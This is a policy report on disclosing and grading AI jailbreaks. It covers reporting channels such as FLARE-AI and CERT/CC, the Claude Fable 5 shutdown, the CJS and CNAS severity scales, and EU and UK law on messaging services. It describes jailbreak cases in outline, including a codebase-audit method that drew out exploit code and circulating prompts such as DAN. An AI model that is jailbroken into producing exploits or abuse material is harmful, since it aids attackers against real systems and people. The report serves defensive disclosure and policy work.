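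A hosted model is in one respect easier to fix than ordinary software, because users never have to install the patch, as they often do with ordinary software. Waiting some weeks before publishing might therefore be enough for many jailbreaks, if they affect only one company's model. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't safe to publish until the slowest company has fixed its own.

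### A clearinghouse, and FLARE-AI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish their grading criteria and accept reports year-round. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse to handle reports for the whole industry. A finder would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The clearinghouse would grade it against a common standard, tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a deadline for fixing it. Afterwards the finder could publish the jailbreak and receive a reward from a fund that the companies pay into. The clearinghouse would also regularly publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them, which no provider seems to do now.

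Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that some of the researchers who built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026, had earlier proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center."

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing it even as evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter answers further questions that depend on the case. Only six answers are compulsory, compared with 15 on one existing form. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that computers can process, suggests which companies and organisations should get it, and lets the reporter choose. The reporter can also download the report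 and send it without leaving a copy on the server.

One place to report a jailbreak is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts review the reports they receive and, if the flaw warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. In principle, a single report of a jailbreak that works on five providers' models could reach all five.

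So far, FLARE-AI is mainly a demonstration. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), at launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. It also cannot make a company respond, so an email from FLARE-AI could go unanswered, as Barton-Cooper's did, although a company may find it harder to ignore a report that its competitors and CERT/CC have also received.

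A successful clearinghouse would have problems of its own. A collection of unpatched jailbreaks would be an obvious target for theft, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. The identity check would put off people who prefer pseudonyms, including many in jailbreak communities. The clearinghouse could also receive far too many reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes technology companies' complaints that poorly researched, AI-generated reports are making the real flaws harder to find. Jailbreaks are at least fairly easy to test automatically, so a clearinghouse could discard many useless submissions before a person read them.

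### Whether a messaging service can pass on what it finds

There seems to be no public route specifically for messaging services to report jailbreak instructions to AI providers. The closest is from Anthropic, which said in a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that it would accept reports of universal biology jailbreaks found on public platforms or forums. A Discord moderator who found one could presumably use the same form as anyone else. FLARE-AI is open to everyone and covers far more kinds of flaw, but the 32 organisations its developers consulted did not include Discord, Telegram or Reddit. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, took part as an AI developer.

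The existing forms also suit researchers better than moderators. Most include a question about which model a flaw affects. A moderator who has just removed a guide from a server may not know which models it works on and has no reason to spend an hour testing it. It would be much easier for the service to send the text as it stands and let the provider check whether it works. The service should also say where the text appeared and how widely it had spread. Longpre and colleagues heard that recipients need to know whether a flaw is already public, but found only two forms with a question about this.

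Privacy is a bigger problem. Forwarding a post from a public channel reveals little that outsiders couldn't already see, but forwarding messages from a private server would give another company part of a conversation that the server's members expected to stay there. The service could reduce this problem by sending only the jailbreak text, without names or account details. Signal and WhatsApp would have nothing to send unless a member reported the message.

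If a messaging service deletes a channel and keeps no copy, the AI provider may have lost its best chance of seeing the jailbreak. If the service sent the provider the text before deleting the channel, the provider could start on a patch at once. Anthropic currently pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks in places where the services' own moderators may already have found and deleted them.

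## Judging how serious a circulating jailbreak is

In June 2026, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how urgently to respond to a reported jailbreak. That month, the US government treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a matter of national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. The dispute took the model offline for almost three weeks and prompted two proposals for grading jailbreaks, one from Anthropic and one from CNAS.

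### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

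Within days, US officials heard that researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic mentions only a team at Amazon, while CNAS writes of Amazon "and several other companies". At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

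The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation and told AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

Only an outline of the government's reasons became public. The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, and CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a fix before giving the company enough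 information to make one.

The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Anthropic said on 12 June that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws, and that it had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that the model had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested, of which there were at least eight, could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

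This is fairly good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the same method could have extracted from Fable 5 on a harder task, and the company with the most to lose ran the tests. The demonstration code also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the results as routine defensive work, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities Fable 5 is supposed to block. Code that demonstrates one simple flaw is far from a usable weapon, but officials who saw a model with Mythos's abilities produce it had some reason to wonder what else the model would produce.

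On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that Anthropic had retrained to block the reported method. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it restricted the model. But CAISI's opinion concerns the safeguards as a whole, and the government does not seem to have published an assessment of this jailbreak, so how serious it was remains in dispute.

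The known trigger for the government's response was a report by professional researchers, not mass circulation. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of a jailbreak for either model, and neither Anthropic nor CNAS connects the file posted on a Russian-language forum with the directive. The government apparently reacted to what the jailbreak might make possible, regardless of how few people had it. That can be reasonable if a single capable user could do enormous damage.

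Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, every leading provider would have to stop releasing new models. This objection is hard to dismiss because every provider's safeguards seem to have some narrow jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, points to a proof that Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST published the same month. The proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt. If some jailbreak always exists, a government needs a way to tell which ones justify drastic action.

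### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

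| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
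| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

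Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further grading. The score drops if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and the attacker needs expert knowledge to tell them apart.

The sum sets a minimum level. Graders can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example when a jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's published examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

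Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding points on a logarithmic scale multiplies the quantity being measured, so the draft implies that risk is roughly capability gain × breadth × ease × discoverability. A jailbreak that becomes public would therefore grow more serious by the same factor whether it was mild or dangerous before. The formula is also consistent with the rule about zero capability gain, because the product is zero when capability gain is zero.

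However, adding the scores can produce odd rankings. A jailbreak that is broad, easy and public but gives attackers only slightly more than they already had can outscore one that is hard to find but gives expert-level help with a single flaw. Graders can raise a jailbreak's level partly to handle cases like the second, so the ratings of the most worrying narrow jailbreaks depend on their judgement.

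### From a trusted reporter to a channel

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that speeds up experienced attackers somewhat, works on several types of flaw and needs a few attempts. It scores C for capability gain, B for breadth and E for ease, where C is above zero. The tester tells only the AI provider, so its discoverability score is 0. Later, someone leaks the text to a public Telegram channel. The text and the model haven't changed, but discoverability now gets the full score, D.

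| Who can get the jailbreak | Discoverability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trusted reporter and the provider | 0 | C + B + E | Starting level |
| Attackers who put in the standard effort of a professional test | Between 0 and D | Between the other two sums | Starting level or higher |
| Anyone who opens the channel | D | C + B + E + D | Starting level or higher |

The level rises if the extra points take the sum past the boundary of the next level. A jailbreak just below that boundary needs few extra points to move up, while one that has only just reached its level may need most of D. A leak doesn't change the level of a jailbreak with no capability gain, which stays at CJS-0 however many people have it, or of one already at CJS-4, the highest level.

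A higher severity level can speed up the response. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for submitted jailbreaks around the clock. But a leak to Telegram will not arrive as a submission, so someone has to notice it and grade the jailbreak again. Telegram's removal of the channel where it leaked would be a poor reason to lower the score, because members may have saved the text.

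The scale also understates differences in how many people can use a jailbreak. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the last, and the leak raises the jailbreak by one level. If 20 people knew the jailbreak before and 2,000 know it now, a hundred times as many people can use it, but its rated seriousness is only five times as high. If the number then rose to 200,000, the rating would stay the same because a public jailbreak already has the full score.

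Giving a confidential report a score of zero assumes that nobody else has found the same jailbreak. CNAS's account of Fable 5 suggests that this assumption can easily be wrong, since researchers at several companies had apparently jailbroken the model within days. If they used much the same method, it was easy to find and deserved a high score even if none of them published it.

Discoverability also increases as methods of finding jailbreaks improve. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an automated method for attacking models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, and CNAS says this method has made jailbreaks easier to find again. A jailbreak that would have taken specialists months to find in 2025 might now take far less time, and its score should reflect that.

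### Why the baseline matters

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show that a jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious because it would have given an attacker something nobody else had. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

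As jailbreak instructions get older, the two scores that change most tend to move in opposite directions. Discoverability rises as people copy the text from private servers to forums and guides, while capability gain falls as ordinary tools and newer models start to offer the same help. The instructions are most dangerous in between, when they have leaked but attackers still can't get that help elsewhere. A grade given on the day of the first report may therefore be too low a month later and too high after a year.

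The baseline also explains much of the disagreement over Fable 5. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak belongs at or near CJS-0. Someone at the Commerce Department could accept that and still worry about harder tasks outside the report. The scale rates a jailbreak on what it has been shown to do, so the rating depends on how thoroughly someone has explored it.

The draft includes other AI models in its baseline of what is widely available, so graders also have to decide whether to count help that another model gives only after a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates, from FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If graders include what an attacker can get from a jailbroken Grok, poor safeguards at one company make jailbreaks of every other company's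 models look less serious.

One reason to include it is that an attacker can switch to the weaker model. But a provider could then use its competitors' failures as an excuse for not fixing its own model. This question does not affect the Amazon case, since Anthropic says that other public models found the vulnerabilities without any jailbreak.

### The CNAS proposal and diffusion

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its own four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. They cover every kind of dangerous content.

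| What the axis measures | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the result is, given what people can already get | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth, within cyber misuse | Universality, within one field or across several |
| How long the model keeps cooperating | No separate axis | Depth, from a single exchange to long tasks that the model carries out by itself |
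| How much skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

It is also useful to rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning how long a task it works for. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. A jailbreak that works on long tasks could let the model carry out most of an attack, whereas a single good answer leaves the rest to the user. The CJS scale accounts for this only indirectly, by giving a higher score for ease when the model does more of the work.

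Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. It is low when a single sophisticated team has the jailbreak, higher when "semicapable groups sharing methods" have it, and higher still when someone has published it openly. CNAS also separates publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Readers can paste a published prompt as it is, but if they have only the technique, they still have to write a prompt that works.

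These steps suit semi-public channels better than discoverability does. CNAS's middle step fits the Discord members who kept the "Anarchy" prompts among themselves in 2023. On the CJS scale, a grader would have to decide whether a server that strangers could find through a directory counts as public. If so, the prompts would get the full score from the first day. If not, they would get a lower one until they reached Reddit.

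CNAS does not combine its four axes into a score, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to cut off a model. It sets out a process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry before judging the risk. Possible responses range from a patch, to restricting access to people who have verified their identity, to a complete shutdown. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their own systems. In the Fable 5 case, testing variants could have shown whether Amazon's method worked on anything harder than the examples in the report.

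### Reach inside closed groups

Both proposals need an estimate of who has a jailbreak, but nobody can estimate this well for closed groups. A Discord server's member count includes people who never open it and leaves out people outside the server who got a copy from a member. Signal and WhatsApp don't know which groups have the text. Graders will therefore tend to score a jailbreak too low until it leaks from the closed group.

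A grader could correct for this by treating a jailbreak as public at the first sign of circulation. That would be safer, but it would put more jailbreaks in the higher levels. Providers would then patch some of them in a hurry, with classifiers that block more harmless requests.

FAR.AI's approach avoids the problem by measuring how much it costs to find a jailbreak from scratch. If skilled testers can break a model for $300, graders can assume that other people already have, whatever happens in private groups. But a jailbreak may be more widely available than its cost suggests, because even an expensive one can be copied for free once a member of the team that found it posts it.

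If an AI provider hosts the model and has the text of the jailbreak, it can also search its stored conversations for the same prompt or close variants and count the accounts that sent them. If five accounts used it in one week and 400 in the next, it is spreading, even if every copy passed through an encrypted group. The count would miss heavily reworded versions and conversations that the provider did not keep, and an app built on the model might appear as a single account even if it has thousands of customers. The count would still be more informative to graders than any estimate of group membership, if the provider shared it with them.

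Software security has moved in the same direction. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, because the scores rate a flaw's theoretical severity and don't show whether anyone is exploiting it. The newer Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Security teams that rely on it can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work. Counting how often people use each jailbreak would be a first step towards a similar system for AI models.

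### Who does the grading

Under the draft, AI companies would grade jailbreaks of their own models. Resilient Cyber argues that this raises the same doubts about credibility as when a software company scores its own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe disputes over severity. With a shared scale, companies and outside testers would at least have to say which score they disagree about.

The rule that nobody may lower a level below the calculated minimum gives some protection, but the company still chooses the scores that go into the calculation. Capability gain is the easiest score to abuse, because a company can set it to zero after finding just one other tool that gives the same results. The Fable 5 episode shows why outsiders should be able to repeat that comparison, since Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was harmless rests on such a test. Anthropic may well have been right. Resilient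 Cyber suggests that Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert who had looked at parts of the Amazon report and discussed it on a podcast, shared Anthropic's view.

Government graders have no product to defend, but they may overreact to a frightening demonstration, and the public can't check their reasoning if they keep the evidence secret. CNAS's plan to have officials reproduce each jailbreak would help more with overreaction than with secrecy.

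Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organisation to maintain the scale, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency. The article also criticises the draft for ignoring where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

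### Misuse outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale covers only cyber misuse, so it leaves out much of what people do with shared jailbreaks. A jailbreak for writing scam messages would probably get no CJS level, and a universal jailbreak that also worked for biological weapons would get a level based only on its effect on cyberattacks. Other scales are broader, such as 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which comes from a programme that pays people for finding jailbreaks. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and includes a test about anthrax, but the score does not depend on how many people have the jailbreak.

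The CJS scale would need more than new examples to cover other subjects, because capability gain is a poor measure of some harms. In January 2026, people could already make sexual images of real women with other tools, including open-weight models. By the reasoning applied to Log4Shell, Grok gave them little or no new capability, and any jailbreak of its image filters would have been CJS-0. Yet Grok produced such images on an enormous scale. Scams are similar, since anyone can write one fraudulent email, and the danger comes from how many people do it and how cheaply. For such harms, a grade should depend mainly on diffusion and ease of use. CNAS's axes could allow for that, although its "unlocks" axis also gives a low rating to capabilities people already have.

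### Revisions and adoption

Anthropic still described the CJS scale as an early draft in late November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

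The Forum's involvement makes a common standard more likely, because several competing AI companies belong to it. The objection about self-grading remains, since the system would be used to grade those companies' own models. No AI company seems to publish the levels it assigns to the jailbreaks it receives, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether two companies would assign the same jailbreak the same level.

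## What the law asks of messaging services

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States seem to have no law against sharing jailbreak instructions in general. Their rules for messaging services cover particular kinds of illegal content, especially child sexual abuse material, terrorist material and intimate images shared without consent. A service has a legal duty to remove jailbreak instructions only when they are closely enough connected to a crime.

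### When sharing a jailbreak is a crime

A general jailbreak such as DAN contains no forbidden question, and people share such texts for research and entertainment as well as for crime. Using one usually breaks the AI provider's terms, and the provider can close the user's account. But those terms are a contract between the provider and its customer, so they do not oblige Discord or Telegram to do anything.

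Sharing instructions for a specific crime, however, may itself be an offence. In the UK, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to knowingly supply an "article" made for use in fraud, and electronic data counts as an article. A seller who advertises a jailbreak for writing scam messages could well be committing this offence, but someone who posts the same text with no stated purpose probably is not. UK terrorism law also forbids people, without a reasonable excuse, to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which might cover a guide to getting bomb-making advice from a chatbot. No court seems to have applied either law to a jailbreak yet.

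The law is clearest about stolen access. The Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that the US, the UK and most EU countries have joined, requires its members to criminalise the sale of passwords and access codes meant for breaking into computer systems. A stolen API key fits that description even if it is sold without a jailbreak. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen keys to sell access to its hosted AI models, along with tools for bypassing their safeguards. The theft made Microsoft's case much stronger than it would have been with the jailbreaks alone.

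The same jailbreak prompt can be lawful in a channel for security researchers and part of a crime in a channel that sells scam kits. A moderator who wants to know whether a jailbreak is illegal may therefore learn more from the messages around it than from its text.

### Public and private channels in the EU

The EU's main law on online services, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has applied in full since February 2024. It relies on other EU and national laws to define illegal content, so a general jailbreak that none of those laws forbids is legal under the DSA.

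The DSA's stricter duties apply to "online platforms", meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public. This includes public channels and open groups, but not private messaging, because the sender chooses who receives each message. Under the law's preamble, a group counts as public only if newcomers are admitted automatically, without a person deciding whom to let in.

By that test, a Telegram group is public if a working invite link to it is posted on a forum, even if no search engine lists the group. The owner could make it private by requiring approval for new members. A jailbreak community can therefore avoid the platform rules without leaving the service, although it would grow more slowly.

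The most important day-to-day duty is "notice and action". Every hosting service, whatever its size, must give people an easy way to report illegal content. The report must explain why the content is illegal and exactly where it is. The service must then decide without undue delay and tell the person who reported it the outcome. The DSA sets no fixed number of hours for this. It is less clear how far the duty extends to private chats that a company stores on its servers.

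A hosting service is normally not liable for what its users store, but it loses that protection if it knows of illegal content and fails to act quickly. A report gives the service this knowledge only if a careful reviewer could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A list of stolen API keys would meet that standard, but a page of role-playing instructions for a chatbot almost never would, so a service that leaves such a page up takes very little legal risk.

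Civil liberties groups object that such rules encourage removal, since a company can be liable for keeping illegal text but is rarely penalized for deleting lawful text. The EU responds that the DSA also protects the person who posted the text. It bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and it requires services to give reasons when they remove something. Users of most platforms can appeal to the company and then to an outside body. The public notice that replaced r/ChatGPTJailbreak cited only a rule number, which would probably not be enough for a European user, though Reddit may have sent the moderators a fuller explanation. These protections help only people who bother to appeal, and someone who posted a single jailbreak under a pseudonym may not.

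The EU has a much faster rule for terrorist content. Since June 2022, a national authority has been able to order a hosting service to remove such content from public view within one hour. The definition includes instructions for making weapons or explosives for terrorist purposes, so it could cover a jailbreak guide written for that purpose and posted in an extremist channel. Critics warned that an hour leaves no time to think. The law includes exceptions for research, journalism and education, and a right to challenge the order, though the challenge usually comes after the removal.

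### Very large platforms

A service faces further duties once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it as very large. It must undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and assess "systemic risks". Designation is based on size and is not a finding of wrongdoing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*).

Reddit is one of the services most recently designated under the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that Reddit had four months, until January 2027, to comply. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) put the deadline at the end of November, but the Commission's own date is safer to use. The Commission also designated ChatGPT, but as a search engine.

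The risk assessment is the only EU duty on messaging services and forums that might cover a general jailbreak. It covers risks to public security and to minors as well as illegal content, so Reddit might have to consider whether its jailbreak forums contribute to such risks even if every post is lawful. Reddit would not automatically have to close the forums, and could instead, for example, stop recommending them to new users. The objection is that a vague duty about lawful speech pressures companies to delete it. The Commission can reply that the assessment also covers risks to fundamental rights, so a company that removes too much fails the same duty.

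In January 2026, the Commission placed WhatsApp under the strictest tier of the DSA because of its channels, which broadcast to anyone who follows them. Private messages and groups stayed outside the platform duties, so those duties apply to a jailbreak posted in a WhatsApp channel but not to the same text in a private group.

Telegram has so far avoided the top tier. It reported about 41 million EU users in early 2024, just below the threshold of 45 million, and later stated that the parts of its service that count as a platform had significantly fewer than that. There is no sign that the Commission has designated it since. Telegram must still handle reports and explain its removals, under the supervision of the Belgian regulator, but it does not have to assess systemic risks or open its data to researchers. This limits both what the law requires of Telegram and what researchers can learn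 about it, though it seems to be the main place where people advertise jailbreaks for sale.

### EU rules on scanning private messages

EU privacy law normally forbids messaging services from inspecting their users' private messages. In 2021, lawmakers passed a temporary exemption that let companies voluntarily look for child sexual abuse material, and they later extended it to April 2026. The dispute since then has been about a permanent law to replace it. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from that law.

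The exemption and the proposed law both concern child sexual abuse, so neither covers jailbreak text. A company that scanned European users' private chats for jailbreaks would need another legal basis, and it is hard to see what that would be.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 reaches further into private messaging. It covers any service, including messaging apps, where users can come across what others have shared, if the service has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK. Email and ordinary text messages are exempt.

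The act defines "illegal content" as content that amounts to an offence. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains that a service needs only "reasonable grounds to infer" an offence, based on the information reasonably available to it, rather than proof to the standard of a criminal court. Once aware of illegal content, the service must take it down swiftly. For more than 130 "priority" offences, it must also take proportionate steps to prevent users from coming across the content.

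The priority offences include supplying articles for use in fraud, so an advertisement for a jailbreak that writes scams could be priority illegal content. The service would also need grounds to infer the seller's knowledge or intention. It has those grounds when the advertisement promises convincing phishing emails, but not when someone posts only the prompt.

A service can comply by following Ofcom's codes of practice or by taking other measures and recording them. The codes recommend automatic matching of known abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. The act prevents Ofcom from recommending in its codes any technology that analyses private messages or their metadata.

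Ofcom has a separate power, under section 121, to issue a "technology notice" that requires a service to use approved software to find and remove child sexual abuse content from both public and private communications. For terrorist content, a notice can cover public communications only. To decide whether a communication is public or private, Ofcom looks at how many people in the UK can see the content, what restrictions there are on access and how easily people can forward it. Under the EU's preamble, the main test is whether someone vets new members, so a Discord server with 50,000 members and a moderator who approves each one could be private in the EU and public in the UK.

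If no suitable technology is available, Ofcom can also order a service to use its best endeavours to develop or find some. Providers of encrypted apps worry most about this power, because the most likely way to comply would be to check messages on the user's phone before encryption.

*Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025), a report from the free-expression group Index on Censorship, argues that such notices would in effect end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the UK and violate the rights to privacy and free expression. Ofcom replies that it can issue a notice only if doing so is necessary and proportionate, and that it will consider whether the service could technically comply, although the act does not require it to. These conditions limit how often Ofcom would use the power, but they do not address the objection that any scanning of an encrypted app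 would affect all its users.

The power also depends on accuracy standards that a government minister has to approve. Ofcom advised on them in May 2026. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favoured accreditation through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing. That is unlikely to reassure people who doubt that the tools work. No messaging service is publicly known to have received a technology notice.

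### Ofcom's investigation of Telegram

On 21 April 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether Telegram was failing in its duties on child sexual abuse material. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Telegram* (2026), the evidence came from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and from Ofcom's own assessment of the service. The investigation doesn't cover fraud, hacking or jailbreaks. In June, The News International's *Telegram faces intense Ofcom scrutiny after alleged arsonist linked to Starmer properties* (2026) reported that Ofcom had also asked Telegram how it detects attempts to recruit people for crimes, which suggests a somewhat wider interest.

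Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw, or to make internet providers block the service in the UK. It must first gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and give the company a chance to respond.

Telegram "categorically denies" the accusations. In a statement reproduced in the Daily Mirror's *Ofcom investigating Telegram over child sexual abuse material concerns*, the company claimed to have virtually eliminated the public spread of child sexual abuse material since 2018, and suggested that the investigation might be part of a wider attack on platforms that defend free speech and privacy. Ofcom (2026) said when announcing the case that the act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere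 can see. This answers the complaint about British censorship abroad, but it is less reassuring to a British user who fears that Telegram will remove lawful channels as a precaution.

According to the same announcement, nine smaller file-sharing services changed their practices after Ofcom stepped in. Three began matching uploads against known abuse images, and six made themselves unavailable in the UK. People often store jailbreak guides on file hosts like these. Blocking British visitors would make a guide slightly harder for them to get, but it would stay online for everyone else.

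Ofcom accepts that the process is also slow. Griffiths (2026), who is in charge of online safety at Ofcom, wrote in *Online Safety Act*, an October letter to a House of Lords committee, that court-led blocking does not allow "particularly speedy action". Griffiths suggested a new power to require urgent interim measures, and court orders that would automatically extend to copies of a blocked site. The second idea is meant to limit displacement, but it applies to whole websites and would do little about a Telegram channel that reopens under a new name.

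### Guides to making abuse images with AI

The UK has also passed one of the few laws that clearly cover some jailbreak instructions. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, widens an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual". The old offence covered advice about sexually abusing children but excluded advice about making computer-generated images. The new wording adds "creating CSA images" (CSA means child sexual abuse) and covers AI-generated images.

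The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains the reason. In March 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation found a widely shared guide on dark-web forums to making child sexual abuse images with a mainstream AI image generator. Two months later it found another, on training a model with existing abuse images. UK law already banned making the images but not possessing these guides.

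Instructions for jailbreaking an image generator to produce abuse images would clearly be advice about creating such images. Possessing the instructions would be enough for the offence, even if no one had tried them. A general jailbreak that someone could also use for this purpose is harder to classify, because its text is not about abuse images. The conversation in which it appeared might determine whether it counts as such advice.

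The act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers any "thing" made for creating such images or facilitating their creation, including "information in electronic form". Read literally, that could include a jailbreak prompt written for this purpose. A court might read the definition more narrowly, because the government said it was targeting AI models that offenders have adapted to create these images.

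A messaging service does not commit this second offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A person who runs a channel is at greater legal risk, because under section 77 anyone who provides, administers or moderates an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse can go to prison for up to ten years. The factsheet emphasises that neither companies without this intention nor ordinary AI developers are the target.

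An offence of possession could apply to researchers and moderators who keep a guide to study or report it, so the law includes defences, such as having a legitimate reason. It also lets ministers authorise organisations to test image generators. A volunteer moderator on Discord would have to rely on the general defence, and would be wise to report the text and delete it.

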